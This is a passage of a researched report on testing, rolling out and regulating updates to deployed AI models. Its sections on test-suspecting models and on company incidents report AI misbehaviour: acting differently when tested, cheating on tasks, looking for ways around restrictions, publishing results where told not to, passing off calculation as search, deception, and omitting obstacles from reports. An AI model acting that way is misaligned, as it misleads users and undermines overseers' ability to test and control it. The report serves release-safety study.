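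Anchoring reduced Qwen's medical improvement from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2, but did not reduce Llama's. It also removes helpful side effects, such as Qwen's small gain outside medicine. Anchoring requires anchor prompts in the format that users will send, and training steps small enough to keep the KL low. On a third model, Mistral-7B, no version reliably qualified for the 5% certificate.

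Leakage can also be low on average but high for a particular group of inputs. One anchored update that taught false facts leaked only 5.3% overall on Qwen, but it changed about nine in ten answers to prompts about neighbouring facts it was supposed to leave alone. A developer who cares about a particular group of inputs needs a separate certificate for that group.

### Why open-ended chat fails the test

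Usama and Qadir also tried 2,000 opening messages from real chats, using a larger model to judge whether two replies had the same substance. Without changing either model, running the messages in different batches altered the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's replies and 11.4% of Llama's. A rounding difference can change one word, and every later word depends on it.

Plain updates altered 40% to 51% of replies. Anchored updates altered 23% to 36%, often close to the effect of a tiny random change to the weights. No version could be certified as altering at most 5% or even 10% of replies, and neither could the unchanged models. The judging model's error rate was not measured, so the percentages are approximate, but the noise is so large that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures.

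For the payments agent, an operator could ignore the wording and compare which tool the agent calls, for what amount and to which recipient. These are closer to multiple-choice decisions than to chat. However, Usama and Qadir didn't test tool calls, and the operator would first need to measure how often the incumbent makes different choices on the same input.

### Is the new model less accurate?

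An operator may care more about whether an update made the model worse than about where it acted. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) tests this by having people label only the inputs on which the old and new models disagree. If the models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so that input can't affect the difference in their accuracy.

Let ρ be the share of inputs on which they disagree, and Δ the drop in accuracy. Then

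|Δ| ≤ ρ.

If two fraud detectors disagree on 1% of invoices, the new one can't be more than one percentage point less accurate, even if it is wrong every time they disagree. An operator who can accept a two-point drop in accuracy doesn't need labeled invoices, only enough unlabeled ones to establish that the disagreement rate ρ is below 2%.

When the disagreement rate ρ is too large for that, Balachandran's method, DISCERN, labels a random sample of the disagreements and applies an anytime-valid test. For a tolerance of ε, the number of labels grows roughly as ρ²/ε², compared with ρ/ε² for labelling ordinary traffic. At 10% disagreement, DISCERN therefore requires about a tenth as many labels.

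In the experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed with no labels at a one-point tolerance. Harmless updates with more disagreement took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every input. The method caught 98.6% of updates that lowered accuracy by two points or more and raised no false alarms. However, the language models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and performed only classification, and the method doesn't cover chat that a judge has to score.

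The sampling rule also must not depend on the outcome. If a company sends cases for review because a customer complained, the labels over-represent mistakes and the guarantee no longer holds.

DISCERN could pass an update that changes many answers outside its intended domain. The medical update, for example, changed one in ten of Qwen's answers outside medicine while making it slightly more accurate there. A company that has written procedures around the old answers might still want to know about such changes.

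### Testing each group of users

An average can also hide harm to one language, region or type of customer. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, test each such slice separately. They release the candidate only if, for every slice,

estimated change in score − uncertainty ≥ −tolerance.

Otherwise the incumbent stays. Many release checks instead block an update only if there is proof of harm, which means adding the uncertainty on the left rather than subtracting it. Such a check is easier to pass when there is less data. Suppose an update lowers a slice's score by 20 points, the tolerance is 5, and the estimate has a standard error of 10. A check that requires proof of harm to block the update would release it 56% of the time, while one that requires proof of adequacy to release it would do so less than 0.1% of the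 time.

In a simulation with 32 slices of 512 examples each, one slice was 0.2 points worse than the tolerance allowed. The rule that tested for harm released the candidate in 99.7% of trials, while the proper test released it in 2.6%. Because the excess harm was so small, the 99.7% figure doesn't show how often the rule would miss severe harm.

Adding slices doesn't require a stricter test for each one, because a harmful candidate still has to pass the test on the slice it harms. But it makes a good candidate more likely to fail at least one test. Testing many candidates on the same data is more dangerous. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates and accepted any that passed, they released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

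Their trials with real data show how much evidence the method needs. They retrained small networks that recognise handwritten digits, treating each digit as a slice. In one experiment, further training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, but every proposed update failed. Each digit had only about 36 test examples, and the tolerance was three points. With so few examples, the general form of their bound leaves an uncertainty of about 41 points. Reducing that to three points would take roughly 6,700 examples per digit.

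Keeping the incumbent has the same drawback as draining: any fault that the update would fix stays in place while the operator gathers evidence.

### Equal scores with different answers

Operators often describe a compressed model as equivalent to the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equivalent, and none came with the individual answers behind it. Five had too little reported data for a numerical check. Singh says that readers can't verify the claims, not that any of them is false.

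Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons between original and compressed models. Churn, the share of questions that switched between right and wrong, was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

Churn also determines how large a test has to be. If c is the churn and m the largest acceptable difference, a test with a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of passing two equally accurate models needs about

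n = 6.18 × c / m².

In one experiment, two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 maths questions, with a churn of 17.7%. Showing that their scores were within two points would have taken 2,730 questions. Halving the acceptable difference quadruples the number of questions needed.

The scoring program can affect a test score more than the model does. Singh kept a model and its replies fixed and changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from each reply, and measured accuracy rose from 23% to 57%. An operator who updates the model and the scoring program together can't tell which of them changed the score.

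### Rare harms and chosen inputs

The same arithmetic applies to harmful actions, counting violations instead of changed decisions. The table shows how many independent inputs would have to produce no violations to give 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below each limit.

| Rate to rule out | Fixed number, one look | Anytime-valid, limit set beforehand | Anytime-valid, any limit |
|---|---|---|---|
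| 5% | 59 | 68 | 158 |
| 2% | 149 | 172 | 451 |
| One in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 3,460 | About 12,400 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 3.5 million | About 19.8 million |

A service with a million sessions a day could collect three million results in three days if it had the resources to run both models on every session. But a person or an automated checker has to recognise each violation. If the checker notices only half of them, three million clean results rule out a violation rate of two in a million rather than one in a million.

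The bound holds only if the test inputs are a random sample of real traffic. Turns from one long conversation are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate sessions. Traffic can also change after the test. If no kind of request becomes more than five times as common, the share of all requests with leaked changes can rise at most fivefold. The test gives no bound for kinds of request that were missing from the sample.

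Test results from one question format may not carry over to another. After Usama and Qadir trained their smallest model on maths problems, 3.4% of its multiple-choice answers outside the declared subject changed, compared with 36.3% of its short written answers to factual questions. Noise accounted for only about six percentage points of the second figure.

For sessions in progress, shadowing is a fair test of only the first turn after a switch. The candidate responds to a transcript containing the incumbent's earlier replies, as it would after a real switch. But the user sees the incumbent's new reply and the session continues from that, so the operator never observes what would happen after several turns under the candidate.

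Attackers choose their inputs instead of sending random ones. Suppose a candidate pays any invoice containing a particular phrase that appears by chance in one invoice in ten million. A test on three million invoices would probably miss the failure, but a fraudster who discovers the phrase can use it every time. Developers therefore also search for failures deliberately, and adversarial auditing is one of the methods in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026). Such a search can prove that a failure exists, but if it finds none, developers can't calculate a failure rate from it because the inputs weren't sampled at random.

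### Models that suspect a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared the two for six models working on long tasks where they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Every model did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and wrong explanations moved the results in opposite directions.

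Tests can also make a model look better than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Fable 5.1 cheated | Fable 5.2 cheated | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
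| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

The added line doubled the apparent benefit of the update, because only the newer version responded strongly to it. This tentative result comes from a few days' work on one task, which peralice chose as the most telling. But it shows how a comparison between incumbent and candidate can mislead even when both are given the same test. A larger sample wouldn't help, since it would only measure more precisely how the models behave when tested.

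Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this check may be getting less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models indicate that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. Evaluators therefore can't conclude that a model didn't suspect a test just because its written reasoning doesn't mention one.

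Shadowing real requests makes a test harder for the model to recognize because the inputs contain nothing a tester invented. It works best for a model that only answers questions. The operator can't let a shadowed payments agent send money, so it has to block the agent's tools or simulate their results, and the agent may recognize the test from a simulated bank.

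## How do AI companies release changes, and what has slipped through?

AI companies test a new version before release, but they expect the tests to miss some faults, so they also watch how it behaves with real users and return to the old version if something goes wrong. Several companies have published accounts of updates that passed their tests and still caused problems.

### From test set to full release

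OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that an update to ChatGPT went through at the time:

1. Offline evaluations run the candidate on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat and personality.
2. Experienced staff talk to the candidate at length and judge whether it behaves as it should.
3. Safety evaluations test its answers to malicious users and in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide. Models that may have dangerous new abilities get extra tests.
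4. In an A/B test, a small number of users get the candidate, and OpenAI compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

If the results are good, OpenAI gives the update to everyone and keeps monitoring it. The safety evaluations that could stop a release were mostly about malicious users. OpenAI used hallucination and deception scores mainly to track progress.

Companies now use some models internally before releasing them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes containing models in isolated environments during research, monitoring them closely while staff use them, and adding protections against misuse when outside users get access.

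The company repeats much of this every few weeks. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, a card for an update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October, an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The two October documents report many of the same evaluations as the September card, including tests of whether a model heeds warnings and resists instructions hidden in material it reads.

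### Continuing the old model's conversations

Most of these tests start with a new conversation and so don't cover the handoff from the incumbent. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that does. The company picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, deletes everything after them, and has the candidate write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. Let r(X → Y) be the rate at which candidate X misbehaves when it continues conversations begun under Y, and r(X) its rate after release. The forecast is that

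r(X → Y) ≈ r(X).

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested forecasts of how often GPT-5-series models would misbehave after release, using about 1.3 million conversations. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was more accurate than assuming no change in only 11 of 20 categories.

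The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator and presents this as a web search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations. Most of the error remained, so the main cause was that the test environment didn't reproduce the real one closely enough.

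Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and services that keep changing. OpenAI gave a language model a copy of the code repository and records of earlier tool calls, and had it imitate the tools. A model asked to tell simulated runs from real ones did little better than chance. The same method could make it harder for a payments agent to recognise that a bank is simulated. But it usually simulates only one reply, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

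### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards that shape the model in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

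Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores a flattering reply 0.2 points below an honest one, and that two changes each add 0.15 points to the flattering reply's score. The honest reply still scores 0.05 points higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering reply scores 0.1 points higher and training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, yet no release test measured it. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and released the update.

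The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the fault. If people tend to reward flattery, a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Some users had the faulty model for up to five days.

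OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems such as deception block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which involved new weights.

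| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Less delay, but weaker answers |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices |
| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The effort setting worked as designed. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to freeze. Internal tests showed that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Anthropic made medium the default, told users about the change and showed them how to reverse it, but most kept the new setting. Anthropic restored high effort as the default after users said they would rather have the better answers.

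The second change is a clear case of a faulty state transformer. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each request, so that the reasons for its previous edits stay in context. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the stored results of processing that text had expired, and the model would have to process it all again. To save time, Anthropic decided to remove the older reasoning once, when the user returned.

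Because of a bug, the program instead removed Claude's earlier reasoning on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. If a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude could also lose its reasoning from the current task. The deletions also prevented the system from reusing stored results, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

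The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had once been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later had Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the code with access to the related repositories, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

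A specification in the style of Hayden and colleagues could have required that, after an idle session resumes and the model reasons on each of the next n turns, the following request contain at least n + 1 blocks of reasoning. With the bug, it would contain only one. This test doesn't require judging the quality of the answers, but somebody has to think of testing a resumed session.

The third change was a line Anthropic added to the prompt while preparing for Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. The line limited the model to at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final reply. Several weeks of testing found no problem. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The line also affected Sonnet 4.6.

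The first two changes overlapped for less than two weeks, and the third began after Anthropic had fixed both. The changes also affected different groups of users. Complaints therefore varied from week to week and were hard to distinguish from the usual ones. Anthropic promised to test every prompt change on each model, restrict model-specific changes to the intended model, and have more staff use the same version as the public. It also promised a longer trial and a gradual rollout for changes that might make the model less capable.

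### Faults in the servers

Developers who used Claude directly through Anthropic's API escaped those three changes. They didn't escape the faults of August and September 2025, which arose in the systems that run the models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three:

- Anthropic's routing system sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers.
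- A wrong setting on one type of server corrupted the text that several models generated.
- A compiler, which translates programs into instructions for particular hardware, contained a hidden bug that affected how Claude Haiku 3.5 selected its next token.

The routing error, which sent requests to servers meant for much longer conversations, began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a load-balancing change then increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server.

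Routing was "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as earlier ones. This form of pinning normally helps keep a session consistent, but here it kept some sessions on the faulty servers. If 0.8% of messages had been misrouted independently, about 8% of ten-message conversations would have contained at least one bad reply. With sticky routing, the share would be closer to 0.8%, but most replies in those conversations would be affected.

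Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so each change to the serving software needs checking on all three. The company promised more sensitive evaluations in more places and better tools for investigating complaints. InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who criticized Anthropic for seeming to lack ordinary unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time. For a compiler bug, comparing the output with a known correct result would be more direct than looking for a slight drop in answer quality.

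### Grok's prompt and surrounding code

Two incidents at xAI in 2025 also came from changes outside the model. In May, the company's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation and bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor replies around the clock.

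In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the code that feeds the model, which was active for 16 hours and made Grok echo extremist posts by other users. In both cases, testing the weights would not have revealed the problem.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

Tests have also prevented a release. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back with them, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

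In 2025, OpenAI rarely blocked a launch because of deception scores alone. Its decision to stop GPT-6.1 Astra before release therefore suggests that it had raised its standards, as it promised to do after the GPT-4o update. The decision also shows the advantage of stopping a model at that stage, because users could stay on the existing model and no sessions had to be rolled back.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's findings that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that they had become easier to manipulate, so it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. The company therefore doesn't require a new model to match the current one on every measure before release.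 A rule like the one Zhang and colleagues propose for groups of users, but applied to each kind of behaviour, would have blocked the release unless the decline was within a preset tolerance.

Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the cause in place. He wants evidence that the model has also improved outside those tests.

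### When the old version disappears

Customers can avoid some updates by pinning a model version, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all allow, according to Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026). But pinning fixes only part of the system. A Claude Code user who had pinned Opus 4.6 would still have received all three changes in spring 2026, and pinning Sonnet 4 did not protect against the routing error in 2025.

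Pinning also ends when the company retires the model. *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (Digital Matters, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 among the shutdowns. An agent that depends on a retired model stops working until someone moves it to another model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek replaced one of its models with another while still accepting requests under the old name. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) reports that from noon in Beijing on 14 September 2026, DeepSeek sent every request for V4 Pro to the smaller V4.1 Flash, which had come out only about four days earlier. A task in progress at noon would have started on one model and continued on the other, even if the customer had changed nothing. DeepSeek said that Flash was faster and did better on the company's own tests, and Flash was also much cheaper.

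The AI Downside describes rerouting as gentler than a shutdown, which is true for a website that needs to keep answering questions. But a shutdown may be safer for an agent that spends money, because an error stops the agent and alerts its owner, while a rerouted agent keeps running on a model that the owner may never have tested.

### How this compares with software updating

The companies say little in their accounts about choosing a safe moment to switch versions. OpenAI gives dates for the GPT-4o rollout but doesn't mention waiting for conversations to finish. Anthropic did wait until sessions were idle to clear old reasoning, but a user with an idle session may only have stepped away partway through a task.

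Conversation history can also weaken a rollback. When OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, open conversations presumably still contained the flattering replies, which the restored model would treat as its own. OpenAI's account doesn't mention removing or marking them. Choi and colleagues found that models can pick up habits from the history they inherit, so some of those conversations may have stayed more sycophantic than new ones.

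A/B tests and gradual rollouts require companies to run two versions at once. Three independent changes, each on for some users and off for others, create eight combinations to test. An unrelated change can also hide a bug. In Claude Code, a change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the idle-session bug in most command-line sessions. Keeping each user on one recorded combination would make such bugs easier to trace.

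Both companies had a general idea of what their products should do, but lacked a test for the property that failed. OpenAI had written down that its models shouldn't be sycophantic, but didn't measure sycophancy. Anthropic knew that medium effort gave up some capability for speed, but its tests couldn't determine whether users would accept the tradeoff. Choosing between capability and speed was a decision about what the product should do, like choosing between the connection limit and the open connections in vsftpd.

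### What gradual exposure can and can't do

The companies argue that real use reveals faults that no earlier test can. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one example, a model that can work independently for very long periods. OpenAI gave it to a limited group of staff and monitored it. The model kept trying where earlier ones had given up, and sometimes looked for ways around its restrictions. The existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour.

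OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of single actions and can pause a session. When the company recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and it judged the cases they missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. Nobody had thought to look for this behaviour before the incidents, so the original tests were unlikely to cover it.

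How much harm a gradual rollout prevents depends on how the operator detects a fault. Suppose an update causes one bad payment per 10,000 sessions, and the service handles a million sessions a day. A full release causes 100 bad payments a day, while a release to 1% of sessions causes one. If noticing and reversing the fault takes three days in either case, the gradual rollout reduces bad payments from 300 to three. But if the operator notices only after 30 complaints, the smaller release runs for 30 days and harms 30 customers before anyone acts.

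Gradual rollout therefore works best for faults that an automatic check can recognise immediately. It works less well for vague ones, such as a coding agent that seems more forgetful than last week. It also has to last long enough for faults to become clear. OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update to everyone in about a day, but it took two more days of monitoring before it was clear that the model was misbehaving.

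Rollback stops further harm but can't undo what has already happened. During the long-running model's internal trial, OpenAI told it to post one task's results only on the company's internal chat, but the model published them on GitHub instead. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7.

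That leak did little damage, but a leak of a customer database would be just as hard to undo, and so would a payment to a fraudster or a decision someone made because a sycophantic model encouraged it. The operator needs a control that works before actions like these take effect. For example, a company could hold the new version's payments for a day during a rollout, so that it can cancel them if it finds a fault.

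## What must be reported or re-approved after a change, and can outsiders check?

OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't ready. Makers of cars and medical devices have less freedom, because some changes require them to have the product assessed again. Europe and California now have rules for changed AI systems too, but most of these rules let the company making the change decide a lot for itself, and few deal with people who are using the system when it changes.

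### When the EU treats a changed system as new

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

A later change may be a "substantial modification". Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains the definition, which comes down to

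unplanned at the first assessment, and (affects compliance or alters the intended purpose).

According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a system changed in this way counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. The Commission's *Article 43* page adds that the assessment is required even if only the current customer will keep using the system.

Changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start are exempt. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43 specifies that the provider must have determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The exemption is the legal counterpart of a declared change envelope, and it benefits providers who describe a wide range of future changes in the first assessment.

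Schnurr uses a retailer's hiring software to show how hard it is to tell which changes are substantial. If the retailer starts using it to choose staff for promotion and adds a feature that analyses video, the change is probably substantial. The Act doesn't clearly settle whether a change is substantial if the retailer only retrains the software on the past year's applications or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model. Any of these could change who gets an interview. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines, which Schnurr suggests should cover prompts, tools and safety filters as well as weights.

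EU guidance on product rules lets a manufacturer skip repeating tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This is sensible for a machine with separable parts but risky for retrained weights, because an update on one subject can change many answers on others, as Usama and Qadir found.

A new assessment also doesn't always involve an outsider, because the provider carries it out itself for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring.

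These rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This can give providers a reason to leave an old system unchanged even when it needs a safety fix. The rules probably don't cover the invoice agent, because paying a company's suppliers isn't a listed use.

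### A planned update that harms another system

Schnurr also describes a hospital where software from several vendors works in a chain. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses A's estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms. A's vendor then recalibrates A on newer data, as its change plan allows, and A becomes more accurate for elderly patients.

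Suppose C uses more sensitive alarms for anyone whose risk is above 20%. Before the update, A scored a certain kind of patient at 24%, and now it scores them at 17%. The new score may be more accurate, but C's vendor chose the 20% threshold using A's old scores. C now waits longer before raising an alarm for these patients, even though C itself hasn't changed. Two patients with the same condition could also have different alarm settings because A scored one before the update and the other after it.

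The $800 payment also happened because a record's meaning had changed. Here each system can pass its own assessment, and no single vendor has made a substantial modification. Schnurr leaves open who should be responsible for the combination.

### General-purpose models

Since August 2025, the Act has imposed separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, including large language models such as GPT-6. Providers must keep their technical documentation up to date, but updating a model doesn't trigger a new conformity assessment. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

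Under those guidelines, a different company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power is easy to measure, but regulators can learn little from it about the model's behaviour. The fine-tuning that made models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects used a tiny fraction of the one-third threshold.

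Providers of the most powerful models have further duties, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet them. A provider that signs the code sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, such as further training or new tools that make the model more capable. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish reassessing the risks before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, unless an exception applies, for example because the model hasn't changed.

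The code therefore covers tools as well as weights, unlike many release checks. But the provider decides whether a change is material, and the code concerns large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons. A change that made idle coding sessions lose their reasoning would probably not count as material.

### Approving a medical update before it exists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers ask for approval of future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describe three parts, and the agency issued the current version of the guidance in August 2025. For software that finds fractures in X-rays,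 a plan might look like this:

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer will retrain the model to miss fewer fractures, and will add support for two more types of scanner.
2. **Modification protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain and test. A new version must find at least 92% of fractures in images from hospitals that supplied no training data, without raising more false alarms than the current version.
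3. **Impact assessment.** Images from the new scanners could cause errors, so the manufacturer will test each scanner separately and withhold support from any that fails.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release every version that complies with it without asking again. The plan can cover both manual and automatic updates. As Healthcare Dive notes, the changes must keep the device within its intended use. Typical candidates are performance improvements and new sources of input. A plan to adopt whatever language model comes out next would be much harder to authorise, because the manufacturer must state in advance what the new version has to achieve and how it will test that.

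An early product with a change control plan was Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff capture usable ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and highlighted its use of the plan in a 2021 action plan. The agency has since authorised change control plans through all three of its main approval routes.

Many devices reach the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the law requires the new device to be compared with the version the FDA cleared, without any changes later made under the plan. Otherwise, the standard for comparison could shift with each update.

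Of the schemes for AI, this one comes closest to addressing the switch between versions. The protocol includes update procedures, which cover deployment, monitoring, communication with users and criteria for rollback, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. These procedures are the natural place to state whether a bedside monitor may change versions while attached to a patient.

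### California's disclosure rule

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report by the time they release a new or "substantially modified" model, but does not require them to get approval. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in them.

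The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a change qualifies, so two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These reports may reveal a bad update that the developer didn't report as a modification.

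### Updating a car

Vehicle regulators have a working scheme that covers both the software and what happens during an update. The EU has applied UN Regulation No. 156 to all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a sound process for managing updates. For each update, it must record the software versions involved and determine whether the change affects anything that regulators approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need to extend the approval or get a new one.

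The software covered by an approval can have its own identification number. An inspector can read this number from the car through a standard port and check whether the car is running an approved version, without relying on what the driver or dealer remembers.

If installing an update while driving could be unsafe, the regulation also requires the manufacturer to ensure that nobody can drive the car until the installation is over. The car must have enough power to finish, and if the update fails, it must restore the old version or enter a safe state. In dynamic software updating terms, the regulation requires quiescence and a fallback. Quiescence is easy to achieve in cars because they are parked most of the day. A busy AI service is never idle as a whole, but a single session can be.

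| Rule | Who decides whether a change counts | Who examines the evidence | Is there a rule for work in progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The provider, though authorities can disagree | Often only the provider | No specific rule |
| EU code for the most powerful models | The provider | The provider, with a report to the AI Office | No specific rule |
| FDA change control plan | The FDA, by authorising the plan | The FDA reviews the plan, and the manufacturer tests each version | Update procedures can include one |
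| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer, with a public report | No specific rule |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | The manufacturer, using a certified process | The approval authority, if the change affects an approval | Yes |

### Comparing samples from two models

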